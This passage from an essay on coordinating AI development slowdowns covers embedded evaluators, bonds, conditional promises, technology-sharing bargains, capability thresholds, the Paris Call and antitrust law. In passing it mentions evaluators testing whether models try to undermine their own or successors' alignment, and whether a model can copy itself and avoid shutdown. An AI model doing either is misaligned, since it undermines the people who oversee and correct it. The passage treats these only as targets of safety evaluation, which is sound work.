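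OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI's terms, set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, let the company redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits it worked under.

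The programme looks much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. For pacing, the time limits may matter as much as the limits on access. Evaluators on a six-week visit can establish what a company is doing during those weeks, but Fudenberg and Koh's result holds only if rivals notice a change whenever it happens.

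### Who makes the company listen?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, and METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

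These objections are stronger against METR as a regulator than as a messenger. An evaluator can tell OpenAI something true about Anthropic without having authority over Anthropic. If Anthropic withdrew METR's access, its rivals would notice and could reasonably suspect it was hiding a serious problem, but they still couldn't make it slow down. METR's social ties could also soften its judgement in either role.

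A permanent standards body could provide some of the missing authority. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed one led by the United States and modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds to police its own brokers. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that by September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. Musk wanted rivals, including three or four Chinese companies, to test each other's models.

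Musk's proposal would have experts do the testing, but they would work for a competitor, which has the bias that an intermediary is supposed to remove. The competitor might exaggerate the faults it found to delay a rival's release. A body with its own staff would have less reason to do so.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change what companies do without other tools, such as common measurement standards and a requirement that companies fix the faults testers find. Verification makes a warning believable, but a company that believes the warning and still wants to win needs some other reason to stop.

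### Paying to be believed

A developer can also show that it is sincere by giving something up. In the two-laboratory race, suppose Laboratory B will pause only if it thinks A will too. If A puts the risk at 20 percent and intends to pause, persuading B raises A's payoff from −1.80 in a race to 0 in a joint pause, a gain of 1.80. If A puts the risk at 5 percent and secretly intends to build, persuading B raises A's payoff from −0.45 to 0.50, a gain of only 0.95. A sacrifice worth between 0.95 and 1.80 would therefore show that A is sincere, because an insincere A would lose more from it than it gained.

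But 0.95 is nearly the full value of victory. A six-week delay is presumably a much smaller sacrifice, so a company that planned to race could accept one and still benefit from B's pause. Even a larger sacrifice would not identify every insincere laboratory. One that agreed the risk was 20 percent but valued victory at 5 instead of 1 would gain 2.40 from B's pause, so it would accept a larger sacrifice than the sincere one would. Sacrifices can therefore identify a developer that thinks the danger is small but may miss one that badly wants to win.

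Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about governments. They ask whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Such restraint differs from slowing down, but doubt about it is one reason China might refuse to join a slowdown. Patell and Guest find that sacrifices a state must make whatever it does later are poor evidence of restraint, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm until it is too strong to stop.

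A refundable cost works better. Suppose each laboratory deposits a bond, which it loses only if it builds while the other pauses. With the risk at 5 percent, A gains 0.50 by building while B pauses, so any bond larger than that makes A prefer to pause if B does. This changes the game from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, even though A's opinion of the risk hasn't changed. A should be willing to sign, because a joint pause is worth 0 to it and a race is worth −0.45. A larger bond also reduces how sure A must be that B will pause before A pauses too, from about 90 percent with a bond of 0.60 to 39 percent with a bond of 2.

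Mengesha suggests such bonds for companies that file emergency plans and then fail to carry them out. Bonds work only if someone can verify whether a company has broken its promise, and if the sum at stake stays valuable. Patell and Guest warn that a sum that looks enormous today might be trivial to a state that had gained overwhelming power and wealth through AI, which they call the power shift problem. The type shift problem is that a government's intentions may change, whether because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

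Promises to an international audience have the first problem, because a country that no longer needs other countries has little reason to fear for its reputation with them. Its own voters may not punish it for breaking a promise to an adversary, either. Patell and Guest also consider making betrayal impossible, for instance by building AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. But the adversary would have to verify that the known systems refuse and that there are no secret ones, and nobody knows how to make refusals fully reliable. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic cases, in which an adversary isn't sure that AI would bring such dominance or that the United States would abuse it. A package of partial reassurances might then be enough to prevent a war.

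### "We will stop if they stop"

A conditional promise protects a developer from having to pause alone. But two developers who each promise to stop if the other stops can both keep building forever without breaking their word. They need something that makes both promises take effect at once, such as a fixed date or a rule, used in many treaties, that the agreement binds nobody until everyone on a list has signed.

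Fudenberg and Koh analyse a strict conditional promise in which both firms pace until either departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. This threat can sustain pacing in their model, but real monitoring is fallible, and one false report would end the restraint for good. Developers would do better with a procedure for checking an accusation before anyone speeds up, although checking adds to the lag before they respond.

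The leader in a technology race could also offer the laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Paying the laggard money instead wouldn't work. If the leader paid in advance, the laggard could take the money and resume racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once the laggard was too far behind to catch up, and a laggard that foresaw this would refuse the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, so the leader has a reason to keep sharing.

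The bargain between the leader and the laggard depends on the gap between them. When being first is very valuable and ordinary advances are valuable too, the bargain can fail if the laggard is too far behind for the leader to take its threat seriously. Under some conditions, it also fails if the gap is too small. The bargain can survive imperfect monitoring, partly because a leader that hides a discovery usually can't sell products based on it.

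The main precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to pursue them and received help with civilian nuclear power. According to Stafford and Trager, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have done so. They acknowledge that military alliances also contributed, and some critics think the civilian help spread weapons technology.

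This last criticism is more serious for AI. The model that designs medicines may also be able to help someone design a weapon, whereas a reactor isn't itself a bomb. The leader might therefore have to share finished medicines or access to a supervised system rather than the underlying methods, and a laggard might not find that valuable enough. American policy in 2026 was also moving away from sharing. The chip controls that Amodei wanted would widen the gap between the United States and China, making China's threat to race less effective and giving the United States less reason to offer a bargain.

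### Deciding together before a dangerous step

Developers could agree to review each other's evidence before any of them trains or releases a system above some level of capability. This would help most with the unilateralist's curse. It would do little when developers start from different priors, because two that initially put the risk at 2 and 30 percent could share all their evidence and still end up on opposite sides of a 10 percent threshold.

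A shared threshold therefore has to refer to something both laboratories can observe, such as whether outside testers find that a model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. A threshold expressed as a probability wouldn't help, because both laboratories could promise to stop at 10 percent and keep that promise while one stopped and the other continued. Even with an observable threshold, they need someone to decide whether a model has met it. METR and Anthropic disagreed over whether the same models had crossed the same early-warning threshold.

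Mengesha adds that companies may resist precise thresholds because vague ones leave them freer to respond to competitors and regulators. Thresholds that raise false alarms will also lose support, and ones that are too lenient may not stop anything in time.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries, ten companies and four civil-society organizations signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists the countries as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Others can still join.

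The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) affirms a "shared interest and common responsibility" in safe AI and recognizes that no single state or company can manage all the risks. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the companies promised mechanisms for shutting down their systems, outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks teeth.

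The alerts are the most useful part because they would give developers evidence they might otherwise get too late. Other fields have shown how to make such alerts work. Mengesha notes that international health rules require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. The Paris Call sets no deadlines. It also sets no common limits on risk, so signatories can't use it to determine when to hold back or to be sure that the others will.

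The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system could still be useful without them, because each company that reports its incidents adds information. A joint pause, however, may fail if even one capable developer stays out.

### Would it be legal, and who would gain?

American competition law almost automatically prohibits agreements between rivals to limit output, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look like one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that a general belief that competition is dangerous is no defence.

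Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to some other remedies. Rivals can lobby together for a law that restrains them all. They can usually also agree on technical standards if the standards are open and don't serve to fix prices or exclude competitors. An independent evaluator also helps, because it can tell two companies whether each is meeting a safety standard without passing on release dates or business plans. A speed limit is safest legally when a government imposes it, or at least approves and supervises it.

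Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the leading companies and their profits. This fear is reasonable because evaluators and audits cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could ruin a new one. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to the most capable systems, which few small companies can afford to build.

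Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests another reply to the suspicion that firms might invent a danger as an excuse for slowing down. A cartel profits by selling less, but in their model two firms that slow down together earn less than they would by racing, unless the danger is real, so they have no reason to invent one. This reply is only partial, because the model has just two firms and leaves out new competitors and customers who might pay more.

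A rule's design is better evidence of its purpose. A cap on the capability of the most advanced systems would make the leading companies wait while others caught up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, and they would lose their advantage. They would keep it under a rule that slowed all companies by the same proportion. Critics who suspect the leading companies of protecting themselves should therefore ask which of the two rules those companies support.

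Leaders could reply that the cap would bring more developers up to the same level, so if it ever failed, many nearly equal competitors would start racing at once. Emery and colleagues' result suggests that such a race could be especially reckless if a small lead were enough to win.
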